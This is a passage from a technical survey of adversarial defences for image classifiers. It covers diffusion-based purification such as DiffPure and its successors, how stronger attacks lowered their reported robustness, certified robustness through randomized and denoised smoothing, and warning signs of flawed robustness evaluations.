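Real generative models add errors of their own. Jang and colleagues proved that a continuous generator cannot reproduce the right number of separate classes if its random codes come from fewer clusters than there are classes. A generator that draws its codes from a single cluster must connect some classes with a bridge of unnatural images, and a projection can end up on that bridge. In their two-dimensional tests, some projections ended up there, and a badly chosen starting point sometimes led to the wrong class.

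They also measured how far the projection ended up from the original point after a change of 0.2. Giving the generator a separate cluster of codes for each class, and training on one class at a time, reduced this error substantially:

| Dataset | Average error, too few clusters | Average error, one cluster per class |
|---|---|---|
| Two half-circles | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Three spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
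| Two concentric circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

With too few clusters, the projection left points further from the originals than the attack had.

### What a projection would need

Even with well-separated classes and an exact projection, the classifier must resist attacks along the manifold. An attacker can submit any natural image within ε of the original, and the projection will leave it unchanged. The attacker may also be able to steer the projection to other natural images up to 2ε from the original. Average accuracy on a test set does not measure whether the classifier is right on all of these images, as it has to be.

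Training with on-manifold adversarial examples is one way to work towards this. When Stutz and colleagues tried it, test error fell clearly on FONTS and EMNIST, but the benefit largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where their generative models fitted the manifold less well. The Robust Manifold Defense of Jalal and colleagues has a similar aim. They point out that with a poor generator, the classifier has to defend against irrelevant images, which may make it less robust on real ones.

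A purifier can be useful without returning the original image, or even the nearest natural one. Liu and Wei found that a diffusion model increased the average L2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and their originals from 1.08 to 3.64. But when they fixed the model's random choices, it mapped nearby inputs to similar outputs, and the typical distance between images in a group of nearby inputs and the group's centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24.

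Under one proposal, a purifier must let the classifier correctly label the purified version of a clean image, and it must bring the images around that clean image much closer together. The accompanying analysis indicates that diffusion models shrink changes that lead off the manifold of natural images but largely preserve changes along it, so the classifier must withstand changes along the manifold on its own.

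## Is purification with diffusion models more robust?

Diffusion models reproduce varied photographs much better than the GANs that defenders had used for purification, which reproduced CIFAR-10 images poorly. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model to build a defence called DiffPure, and reported that it was more robust on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training. In later tests, its robustness was a third lower than they had reported, and much lower still against an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly.

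### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Its forward process damages a training image x₀ in many small steps, typically 1,000. Each step shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε,

where βₜ is a small preset number and ε is fresh random noise. Adding Gaussian noise repeatedly has the same effect as adding a larger amount once, so a program can jump straight to step t:

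xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, with ᾱₜ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − βₜ).

As t grows, ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 and the picture dissolves into noise.

A network ε_θ learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy image xₜ and the step number t by minimising the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖², so it can denoise images at every noise level. By Tweedie's formula, dividing its prediction by −√(1 − ᾱₜ) gives an estimate of the score, ∇ log pₜ(xₜ), which points towards more probable images.

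The reverse process removes a little of the guessed noise at each step:

xₜ₋₁ = [ xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t) ] / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ z,

where z is fresh noise of strength σₜ. Starting from pure noise, the full set of steps produces a new, realistic image. A variant called DDIM leaves out the fresh noise and can take much larger steps.

### Energy-based and score-based forerunners

Two defences from 2021 already moved images towards more probable ones, without a forward noising process. Hill and colleagues used an energy-based model, which gives every image x a number E(x) that is low for natural images. Their defence cleans an image by Langevin dynamics, a noisy walk downhill:

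x ← x − η ∇E(x) + √(2η) · z,

where η is the step size. Yoon, Hwang and Lee trained a network to estimate the score directly and followed it in a similar walk.

Nie and colleagues list CIFAR-10 accuracies of 54.9% for the energy-based defence and 70.0% for the score-based one, under BPDA with EOT at 8/255. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim later attacked the score-based defence using gradients computed through the defence's purification steps. Its accuracy was 66.9% in their BPDA test and 33.5% under the new attack.

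### How DiffPure cleans an image

DiffPure adds noise to the incoming image x′ up to a chosen time t*, using the same formula as in training:

x(t*) = √ᾱ · x′ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε.

It then runs the reverse process from t* back to 0 and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. In the main CIFAR-10 test, t* is step 100 of 1,000. The defence can use an existing diffusion model and doesn't require retraining the classifier.

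Nie and colleagues justify the added noise with a theorem. Let pₜ be the distribution of clean images after t steps of noise, and qₜ the distribution of adversarial images after the same noise. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(pₜ ‖ qₜ), the average of log(pₜ/qₜ) over images drawn from pₜ, is zero only when the two distributions match. The theorem is that

dD(pₜ ‖ qₜ)/dt ≤ 0,

with equality only if pₜ = qₜ. Enough noise therefore makes clean and adversarial images almost indistinguishable, and a good reverse process should turn both into natural images. But the theorem doesn't say how close the distributions are at any particular t*. Nor does it guarantee that an image returns to its own class, as Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, point out.

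Too much noise erases the object as well as the attack. Nie and colleagues found that as t* grew, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best setting was 75 steps for L∞ attacks at 8/255, 100 for L2 attacks at 0.5, and 150 for an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their colours. *DiffAttack* (2023) found a similar pattern, but attributed the lower robustness with few steps partly to gradients being easier to compute. If so, more noise seemed to help partly because it made the gradients harder for the attack to compute.

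A second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ + √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) · C₁ + ½ log(1/ᾱ) · C₂,

where δ is the attacker's change, C₁ is at least √(2n) for n pixel values, and C₂ depends on the size of the score. This bound can never be smaller than the attack itself. For CIFAR-10, the middle term alone exceeds 13 on the 0 to 1 scale, while an attack at 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that purification brings an image closer to the original.

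### Does the noise drown the attack?

Lee and Kim give the usual noise schedule, in which βₜ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. After 100 steps ᾱ is about 0.897, so DiffPure multiplies the image by 0.947 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.321. Diffusion models usually scale pixels to between −1 and 1, so this standard deviation is 0.160 on the 0 to 1 scale. On that scale, the attacker's change of 8/255 to each value shrinks to 0.030, less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

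The comparison reverses for the image as a whole. The attacker's changes to the 3,072 values combine along one direction, with a total length of 0.030 × √3,072, or about 1.65. The noise spreads over every direction, so its typical size along the attacker's direction is still only 0.160, about a tenth of the attack's. Even after 300 steps, the most that Lee and Kim tried, the attack would be nearly three times larger than the noise.

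Noise alone therefore doesn't destroy a coordinated change. What happens to the change depends on the denoising network, which an attacker can also target.

### The original robustness figure

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack at 8/255, averaging gradients over 20 random draws. DiffPure had 70.64% accuracy under attack and 89.0% on clean images. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, had 65.2% accuracy under attack.

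DiffPure also did well across different types of attack. With another classifier, it was 70.0% accurate under the L∞ attack, 70.9% under an L2 attack of size 1, and 55.0% under the pixel-shifting attack. A network adversarially trained against the L∞ attack was 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% accurate under the same attacks.

Ordinary backpropagation through all 100 steps would have taken too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to recompute the cleaning path in reverse and carries the gradient along it. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but the solver makes small errors at each step, so the gradient may not match the images that DiffPure produced.

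### Tests with better gradients

Lee and Kim compared gradients from the adjoint method with gradients computed through a shortened version of the purification process, which they call a surrogate. Their PGD attacks took 200 steps, with 20 random draws per step.

| Attack on DiffPure (same classifier design, 8/255) | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | identity stand-in | 81.5% |
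| PGD with EOT | adjoint | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack, original test | adjoint | 70.6% |
| AutoAttack | surrogate | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT | surrogate | 46.8% |

PGD did worse than AutoAttack with adjoint gradients but far better with surrogate gradients. Changing only the attack would therefore not have revealed a problem.

BPDA did worst because DiffPure changes every image too much for the identity function to approximate it well. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares purifiers on clean inputs and reports that blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers make substantial structured changes.

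*ADBM* reports a PGD attack with full gradients, computed by checkpointing. The attack again used 200 steps and 20 draws, and it left 45.8% accuracy. Lee and Kim's method had left 51.1%, with a larger classifier than the one in the table. Using 40 draws or 400 steps made no real difference, so the original overestimate was due more to poor gradients than to too few draws.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found further faults in other researchers' checkpointing code. In some programs, rounding made the backward pass evaluate the network at slightly different diffusion times from the forward pass. Others didn't reuse the forward pass's random numbers, which matters for some variants of DiffPure. Many also processed random draws one at a time, which was so slow that researchers used too few and got noisy gradients.

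After correcting these faults, Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack for only ten steps and measured a robust accuracy of 48.0% for DiffPure. Three groups using different code have now measured values between about 46% and 51%. With test sets of 256 or 512 images, differences of a few points can easily be due to chance.

### One attempt or many

All these figures come from purifying each finished adversarial image once. DiffPure draws new noise every time, so the same image may fail to fool the classifier on one attempt and succeed on the next. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single test underestimates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit an image, for example to a login system.

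Suppose DiffPure mislabels a certain image on 20% of its random draws. The image would usually pass a single test. An attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. But if the defender purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, the label will be right at least 96% of the time.

Kassis and colleagues measured both cases on CIFAR-10, using 256 images, a budget of 8/255 and up to 100 attack steps.

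| Attack | Correct on all ten draws | Correct by majority vote of ten |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| AutoAttack, full gradients | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| DiffHammer, corrected gradients | 10.2% | 38.3% |

The first column is a harsh measure because Kassis and colleagues tested ten draws after every attack step and stopped at the first mistake, which gave an attack up to 1,000 chances. DiffPure kept 30.9% when they tested only the finished image 20 times, though that test also used a smaller classifier and a shorter attack.

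The relevant accuracy figure depends on whether the application lets an attacker retry. Against an attacker with only one attempt, the defence works a little under half the time. If the attacker can easily retry, as a spammer can, accuracy on one random draw is a poor measure of security. A majority vote restores some protection but takes ten times as much computation.

Wang and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over all draws mixes useful directions with misleading ones, so their attack, DiffHammer, concentrates on the draws that look vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues reply that accurate gradients make this unnecessary. The measurements don't settle the matter. DiffHammer did better against DiffPure in the first column, but against a variant called GDMP it left 25.4% by majority vote, compared with 16.8% for the ordinary attack.

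### Purifiers that look back at the input

GDMP repeatedly steers the purified image towards the input image to preserve its content. If the input is adversarial, this can reintroduce the adversarial perturbation. GDMP's accuracy was 75.6% under BPDA and 24.1% under Lee and Kim's attack.

MimicDiffusion builds its output entirely from noise, using the incoming image only as a guide. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The guidance is computed as a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software doesn't do by default. The attack in the original test therefore had no meaningful gradient to use. Kassis and colleagues supplied the missing derivatives and drew 128 purified copies of each image. The classifier labelled all 128 copies correctly for only 2.7% of images, and the majority vote was correct for 25.8%.

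### Attacks with smooth changes

Most attacks produce grainy patterns, which DiffPure's noise can mask. Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It passes the image through a chain of adjustable blurring filters, with separate weights for every pixel, and tunes those weights together with a direct change to the image. The altered image must stay within a distance of 0.05 from the original, as measured by a network trained to assess visual similarity, but there is no L∞ limit.

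DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 draws. This figure can't be compared directly with results at 8/255, because the attacker is allowed to change some pixels by much more. The similarity network is also only a substitute for human judgement, though Kassis and colleagues took the threshold from earlier work that had tested it. Adversarial training did no better here, and putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier left 0.8% accuracy.

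*TARO* reports that the same attack reduced another version of DiffPure to 0%, while the purifier it proposes, also called TARO, stayed substantially more robust. TARO also withstood smooth adversarial images made against DiffPure, but this is a weaker test because the images weren't made against TARO.

### What produces the remaining robustness?

Liu and Wei found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the originals, contrary to the original explanation that it removes the attack and recovers the clean image. Purification also reduced the images' visual similarity to the originals from 0.965 to 0.796 on a standard score where identical images get 1. The same thing happened with random noise in place of an attack.

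Purification made attacked images as a group statistically more like clean ones, as the first theorem suggests. But across purifiers and noise levels, a closer match didn't reliably mean higher robust accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also finds that purifiers rarely reverse the attacker's change and more often smooth it into a consistent direction, which weakens its effect.

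The second explanation is randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tests it by giving the attacker the random numbers that DiffPure will use. Accuracy fell to 16.8%, according to Liu and Wei's summary. If this explanation is right, DiffPure removes little of the attack and works mostly because the attacker can't predict which perturbation direction will succeed on the next random draw.

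Liu and Wei varied DiffPure's random numbers and the incoming image separately, keeping the image within the range an attack could reach. The random numbers accounted for about 170 times as much variation in the output as the image did. An attack averaged over many draws therefore points in a different direction from the best attack on any one draw, and EOT can't remove that difference. They call this gradient masking. But an attacker who has only one attempt and can't predict the draw faces the same difficulty, so the protection is real in that setting.

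Part of the apparent benefit came from weak attacks, however. Nie and colleagues found that removing the fresh noise from the reverse process reduced robust accuracy from 70.6% to 39.9%. In a similar comparison with full gradients, *ADBM* finds a smaller drop, from 45.8% to 41.2%. Most of the original 31-point gap came from noise disrupting the attack's gradients.

The third explanation, compression, accounts for the robustness that remains when the random numbers are fixed. Purification moves nearby images closer together, which leaves an attacker less room to change the classifier's answer. Liu and Wei found that the amount of compression predicted how much robustness remained. This supports a modest version of the original hope, that DiffPure weakens many adversarial changes even though it doesn't restore the clean image.

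Kassis and colleagues offer a more pessimistic theory. They prove that an attack that uses gradients through DiffPure acts on the whole purification process, and so steers the diffusion model towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem describes what the attack optimises but gives no success rate, so their case depends on the measured accuracies.

Randomness protects much better against attackers who have no gradients. *ADBM* reports three query-based attacks and one transfer attack on photographs of house numbers, all by attackers who knew nothing about the purifier. DiffPure averaged 92.2%, compared with 81.4% for the best adversarially trained network.

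### Newer purifiers

Several groups have tried to improve on DiffPure. *Purify++* (2023) recommends a diffusion process that adds noise without shrinking the image. On MNIST, the robustness of this process stayed about the same across nearly all noise levels, and it did better than DiffPure's kind of process at its best setting.

*ADBM* changes the training instead. Ordinary diffusion models are not trained on adversarial images, so *ADBM* fine-tunes one to turn noisy attacked images back into the clean originals. It generates the training attacks against the purifier and classifier together, which avoids the mistake that weakened the HGD denoiser. In the paper's comparison under an L∞ budget, robust accuracy rose from 42.2% with DiffPure to 47.7% with ADBM. The best adversarially trained network reached 70.7% under the same budget, but only 8.5% under an L1 attack, where ADBM reached 49.6%.

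Lee and Kim proposed running the whole purification eight times, with less noise in the early runs and more in the later ones.

NADD adds far more noise than DiffPure. In the units that NADD uses, DiffPure's setting corresponds to a noise level of about 0.34, and NADD's goes up to 16. Hardly any of the picture survives that, so NADD mixes the incoming image back in during the reverse process. At each step it pulls the result towards a target,

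x̄ = x′ + u,

where u is a random change whose length lies between a minimum and a maximum. The minimum is meant to stop NADD from copying the attack exactly. The pull also ends before the last steps. When Nguyen and colleagues left it on until the end, robust accuracy was close to zero, because the model rebuilt the attacker's change.

Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, use a different signal. Their network hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. Adversarial changes disturb the way it relates one patch to another, so the reconstruction gets worse. The defence adjusts the image in small steps to reduce the reconstruction error R:

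x ← x − λ · sign(∇R(x)),

where λ is the step size. The best version builds on a diffusion model and fine-tunes it with the classifier's loss.

| Purifier on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gradients in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBM (2024) | 91.9% | 47.7% | full |
| DiffPure run eight times (2023) | 90.2% | 55.8% | surrogate |
| NADD (2026) | 90.2% | 59.5% | full |
| AMRM-Pure, best version (2026) | 93.1% | 62.1% | described as exact |

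All four tests used PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. The classifiers differ. These results are comparable with DiffPure's 46% to 51%, but not with results from the stricter tests that allow repeated attempts.

The figures for NADD and AMRM-Pure come only from their designers. NADD needs fewer than 40 steps, so a full gradient fits in memory. But the input image affects the result through both the initial noising and the later pull, so an attack has to account for both. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD for future work.

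A more basic problem with AMRM-Pure is that its cleaning steps use the sign function, which is flat except where it jumps, so its exact derivative is zero. The exact gradient is therefore the same as if each cleaning step left the image unchanged, which is also what BPDA assumes when it uses the identity. Yet Dou and colleagues report 85.4% under BPDA and 62.1% under their main attack, so the main attack presumably used some other approximation of the sign function. Other approximations might lower the figure further, so 62.1% is a weak guide to AMRM-Pure's robustness until someone tries them.

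### The cost of purification

DiffPure runs a large network 100 times for each CIFAR-10 image before the classifier runs once. Nguyen and colleagues timed several purifiers on ImageNet photographs with one high-end GPU. DiffPure took 4.1 seconds per image, the eight-run version 47 seconds, and NADD 1.1 seconds. Dou and colleagues timed batches of 32 images on slower hardware. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure took 12.4 seconds per batch and the best version of AMRM-Pure took 29.7. On ImageNet, DiffPure was the slower of the two, taking 81.5 seconds compared with 62.5 for AMRM-Pure.

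Much of this computation may be unnecessary. *ADBM* reports that when DiffPure used a single large DDIM step instead of the original 100 steps, its robust accuracy fell from 45.8% to 41.4% and its clean accuracy rose slightly. The single-step version adds noise and then denoises once, as do some methods that prove a minimum level of robustness. It is also much easier to attack properly, because the gradient passes through the diffusion network only once.

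Diffusion purification with many denoising steps takes a lot of compute to test as well as to run. An attack with 200 steps, 20 draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw needs 400,000 forward passes through the diffusion network for every image, plus the backward passes. Researchers therefore usually test diffusion purifiers on 256 or 512 images instead of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With 512 images, sampling error alone can shift a robust accuracy near 50% by about four percentage points in either direction.

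## Can a denoiser give a provable guarantee?

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robustness, as DiffPure's falling scores show. Randomised smoothing is a way of classifying images that gives a lower bound, because it comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. A denoiser can be part of this method.

### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a new one, g. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise of strength σ to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer:

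g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + σξ) = c ), where ξ is standard Gaussian noise.

Let p be the probability that f gives the winning class to a noisy copy. If p is above ½, then g gives the same answer for every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. R is the certified radius. If the probability q of the runner-up is also known, R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

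The certified radius guarantees that the prediction stays the same within that radius, but not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

### Why the proof covers any classifier

The noisy copies form a cloud around x. An attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud by δ, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change.

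Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes, among all those that give class A a share p of the original cloud. It is one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, and with class A on the side that the cloud is leaving. For A to have a share p of the original cloud, this boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, A's share is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ ),

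where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least as many votes.

The proof doesn't use the gradients of f or any other detail of how f works. The guarantee holds even if the classifier rounds pixel values, makes random choices or contains a badly flawed network. Obfuscated gradients can't inflate the result, because computing it doesn't involve an attack. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone.

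Suppose σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.32. If an attacker makes a change of length 0.2, the winning class keeps at least 68% of the votes. At 0.32, the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed.

On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.32 covers every L∞ change of up to 0.32/√3,072, or about 1.5/255. Covering the usual budget of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74. To reach that radius with σ at 0.25, f could misclassify no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion. Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also lowers p by making the copies harder to classify.

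### What the denoiser does

Ordinary classifiers do badly on images with this much noise. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training f on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) keeps an existing classifier and puts a denoiser D in front of it, so each vote is f(D(x + σξ)). The denoiser and classifier together form a classifier, so the theorem applies to them.

The denoisers of Gu and Rigazio and of Liao and colleagues, which had no guarantee, had to remove the attacker's change, and an attacker could search for an input on which they failed. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser has to remove only the Gaussian noise that the defender adds. Good average performance is enough, because the vote averages over the noise. If the denoiser handles many of the noisy copies badly, p falls and the certified radius shrinks.

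Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and compared two losses:

- The pixel loss is the usual squared error of a denoising autoencoder.
- The stability loss is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the denoised image and the label it gives to the clean image.

The classifier stays fixed under both losses. The stability loss left strange artefacts in the denoised images but gave higher certified accuracy. Similarly, Liao and colleagues' denoiser protected its classifier better while leaving more pixel noise.

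Training a denoiser with the stability loss requires gradients through the classifier, which defenders can't get if they can only query it. For this case, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser using gradients from other networks, 14 of them for CIFAR-10. They used a similar method to certify predictions from four commercial image-recognition services without access to their models.

| CIFAR-10 system | L2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
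|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 7% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| With denoiser, classifier can only be queried | 45% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| With denoiser, full access to classifier | 56% | 41% | 19% | 13% |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 59% | 45% | 21% | 13% |

With full access, the denoiser did nearly as well as retraining the classifier. But clean accuracy was only 72% at the smallest radius and 44% at the two largest.

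### Using an off-the-shelf diffusion model

A diffusion model is already a denoiser for many noise levels. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put an existing one in front of an existing classifier and trained nothing. They only had to find the diffusion step t whose noise matches σ. Smoothing adds noise to the image at full strength, whereas a diffusion model also shrinks the image by √ᾱₜ, so the two match when

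σ² = (1 − ᾱₜ) / ᾱₜ,

with σ measured on the model's own pixel scale. The defence multiplies the noisy image by √ᾱₜ and passes it through the network once.

DiffPure would take many small steps from there. Carlini and colleagues found that the full process produces sharper pictures but adds details that weren't in the original, sometimes turning the object into something else. A single pass gives a blurrier image that is usually more faithful. It also takes far less computation, which matters when each certificate needs 100,000 noisy copies. A newer sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than a single pass, raising one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64% to 73% at σ = 0.5, but it ran the network 35 times per copy.

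Training the diffusion model on many noise levels helped at each level. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of denoised images when the diffusion model was trained only on that level, and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range.

### The best certified results on CIFAR-10

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) removes the separate classifier and uses a diffusion model that can take a class label as an extra input. For each noisy copy, the method measures how well the model reconstructs the image given each possible label, such as cat or dog, and chooses the label with the smallest error. As before, the guarantee comes from the vote over noisy copies.

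Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the classifier and trained it to cope with the denoiser's mistakes. If the model's guess at the noise is ξ̂, the denoised image is

x̂ = x + σ(ξ − ξ̂),

so any error in the guess remains in the picture, multiplied by σ. Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned classifiers on randomly chosen denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead adjust the noise in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, then train on the result. This resembles adversarial training, except that the search is over the defender's own noise.

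| Denoiser or classifier | L2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, nothing retrained (2022) | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Diffusion model as classifier (2024) | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| Classifier trained on the worst denoising errors (2025) | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |
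| L∞ change covered by the radius | 1.15/255 | 2.3/255 | 3.45/255 | 4.6/255 |

Each figure comes from the noise level that did best at that radius, so a single system may not reach every figure in its row. The 2022 rows use a large classifier trained on extra photographs, while Hedayatnia and colleagues used a much smaller one. With that smaller classifier, ordinary fine-tuning certified 57.0% at a radius of 0.5 and 42.8% at 1.0, so the new training added 5.8 and 3.8 percentage points. They ran the certification on 500 images, so chance could account for much of these gains.

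On MNIST, Hedayatnia and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. That radius covers L∞ changes only up to 0.045, compared with the usual MNIST budget of 0.3.

Some of the main competing methods now need neither noise nor a denoiser. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network whose output can't change by more than its input does, measured by L2 length. If the top class's score leads the next by M, no input change with L2 length below M/√2 can alter the predicted class. One pass through the network gives both the prediction and an exact certificate. The paper reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than earlier networks of this kind. But the network has to be designed and trained for this purpose, whereas a denoiser can protect a classifier already in use.

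### Samples, abstentions and norms

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender must estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound for p, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. The certified radius depends strongly on the number of copies. With σ = 0.25, winning 90 votes out of 100 certifies a radius of about 0.19, while winning 90,000 out of 100,000 certifies 0.32. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ.

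Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds. Carlini and colleagues' larger system processed 825 noisy copies a second, so it would take two minutes per image and two weeks for the whole test set on one GPU. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image, but their most accurate version needed about a billion network evaluations. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster, using a locally linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise.

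Predicting without a certificate takes fewer copies, but the system abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which can bring the vote so close to a tie that the system often abstains. The proof guarantees that g's answer won't change within that radius, but the program that estimates g can still abstain.

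The Gaussian guarantee also applies directly only to L2 changes. Other noise gives guarantees in other norms, such as uniform noise for L1, but the denoiser then has to train on that noise. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) reports 79.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 8/255 (about 0.031), whereas 8/255 is usually an L∞ budget. An L2 change of that size, spread evenly over the image, moves each colour value by about a seventh of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

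A certificate also depends on correct software. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws in the published code for a different certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

### How far apart are the two bounds?

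A system's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best known attack. Better attacks lower the upper bound, and better proofs or a larger number of noisy copies can raise the lower bound. Clean accuracy is also an upper bound, since an attacker can leave the input unchanged.

For small L2 changes, these bounds are fairly close. Chen and colleagues' system has a clean accuracy of 91.2%, which is the upper bound on its robust accuracy. The lower bound is 82.2% at a radius of 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5. At a radius of 1.0, the robust accuracy of Hedayatnia and colleagues' system is between 46.6% and 75.2%.

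The gap is much wider at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack, from an adversarially trained network with no guarantee. A certificate needs an L2 radius of 1.74 to cover that budget. Hedayatnia and colleagues' system has a certified accuracy of 46.6% at a radius of 1.0, and certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows, so it is at most 46.6% at 1.74. That is at least 27 percentage points below the best attack-tested result, although the two results come from different systems. Part of the gap arises because the L2 guarantee must also cover large changes to a few values, which an L∞ attacker can't make.

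DiffPure shows how little a proof can establish at this budget. It becomes a smoothed classifier when it takes a majority vote over many random draws. Its 100 steps of noise correspond to a σ of about 0.17, so even 100,000 unanimous votes would give a certified radius of only about 0.64, which covers L∞ changes of about 3/255. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 is therefore zero, although it kept about 38% accuracy under the attacks Kassis and colleagues ran against a majority vote of ten.

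## How do tests of these defences go wrong, and what does a sound test require?

Certificates cover only small changes, so most claims that a transformation makes a classifier robust still depend on failed attacks. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack refutes such a claim, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. An attack may fail because few adversarial examples exist or because the attack was too weak to find them, and the measured accuracy can be the same in both cases.

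In conference slides, Athalye and colleagues conclude that testing a defence should mean trying hard to prove it wrong and failing. This is difficult when the tester also designed the defence and hopes it will pass. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the field's standard guide to testing, gives the possibility of a real attack on the system as one reason for the effort.

### Five warning signs

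Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack failed through its own faults:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM does more damage than an iterative attack such as PGD. PGD can correct its course after every step, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the gradients are probably misleading the attack.
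- An attack with no size limit succeeds less than 100% of the time. Such an attacker could swap the image for one of another class, so any remaining accuracy comes from a weakness in the attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Trying 100,000 random points within the budget is a very inefficient search, and it shouldn't succeed where a directed search fails.
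- A much larger budget barely helps the attacker. It permits every change that the smaller budget did and many more, so success should rise clearly.

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the second sign, because transferred examples reduced its accuracy more than white-box ones did. Defense-GAN showed the third sign when it kept over 90% accuracy against an attack with no limit on perturbation size.

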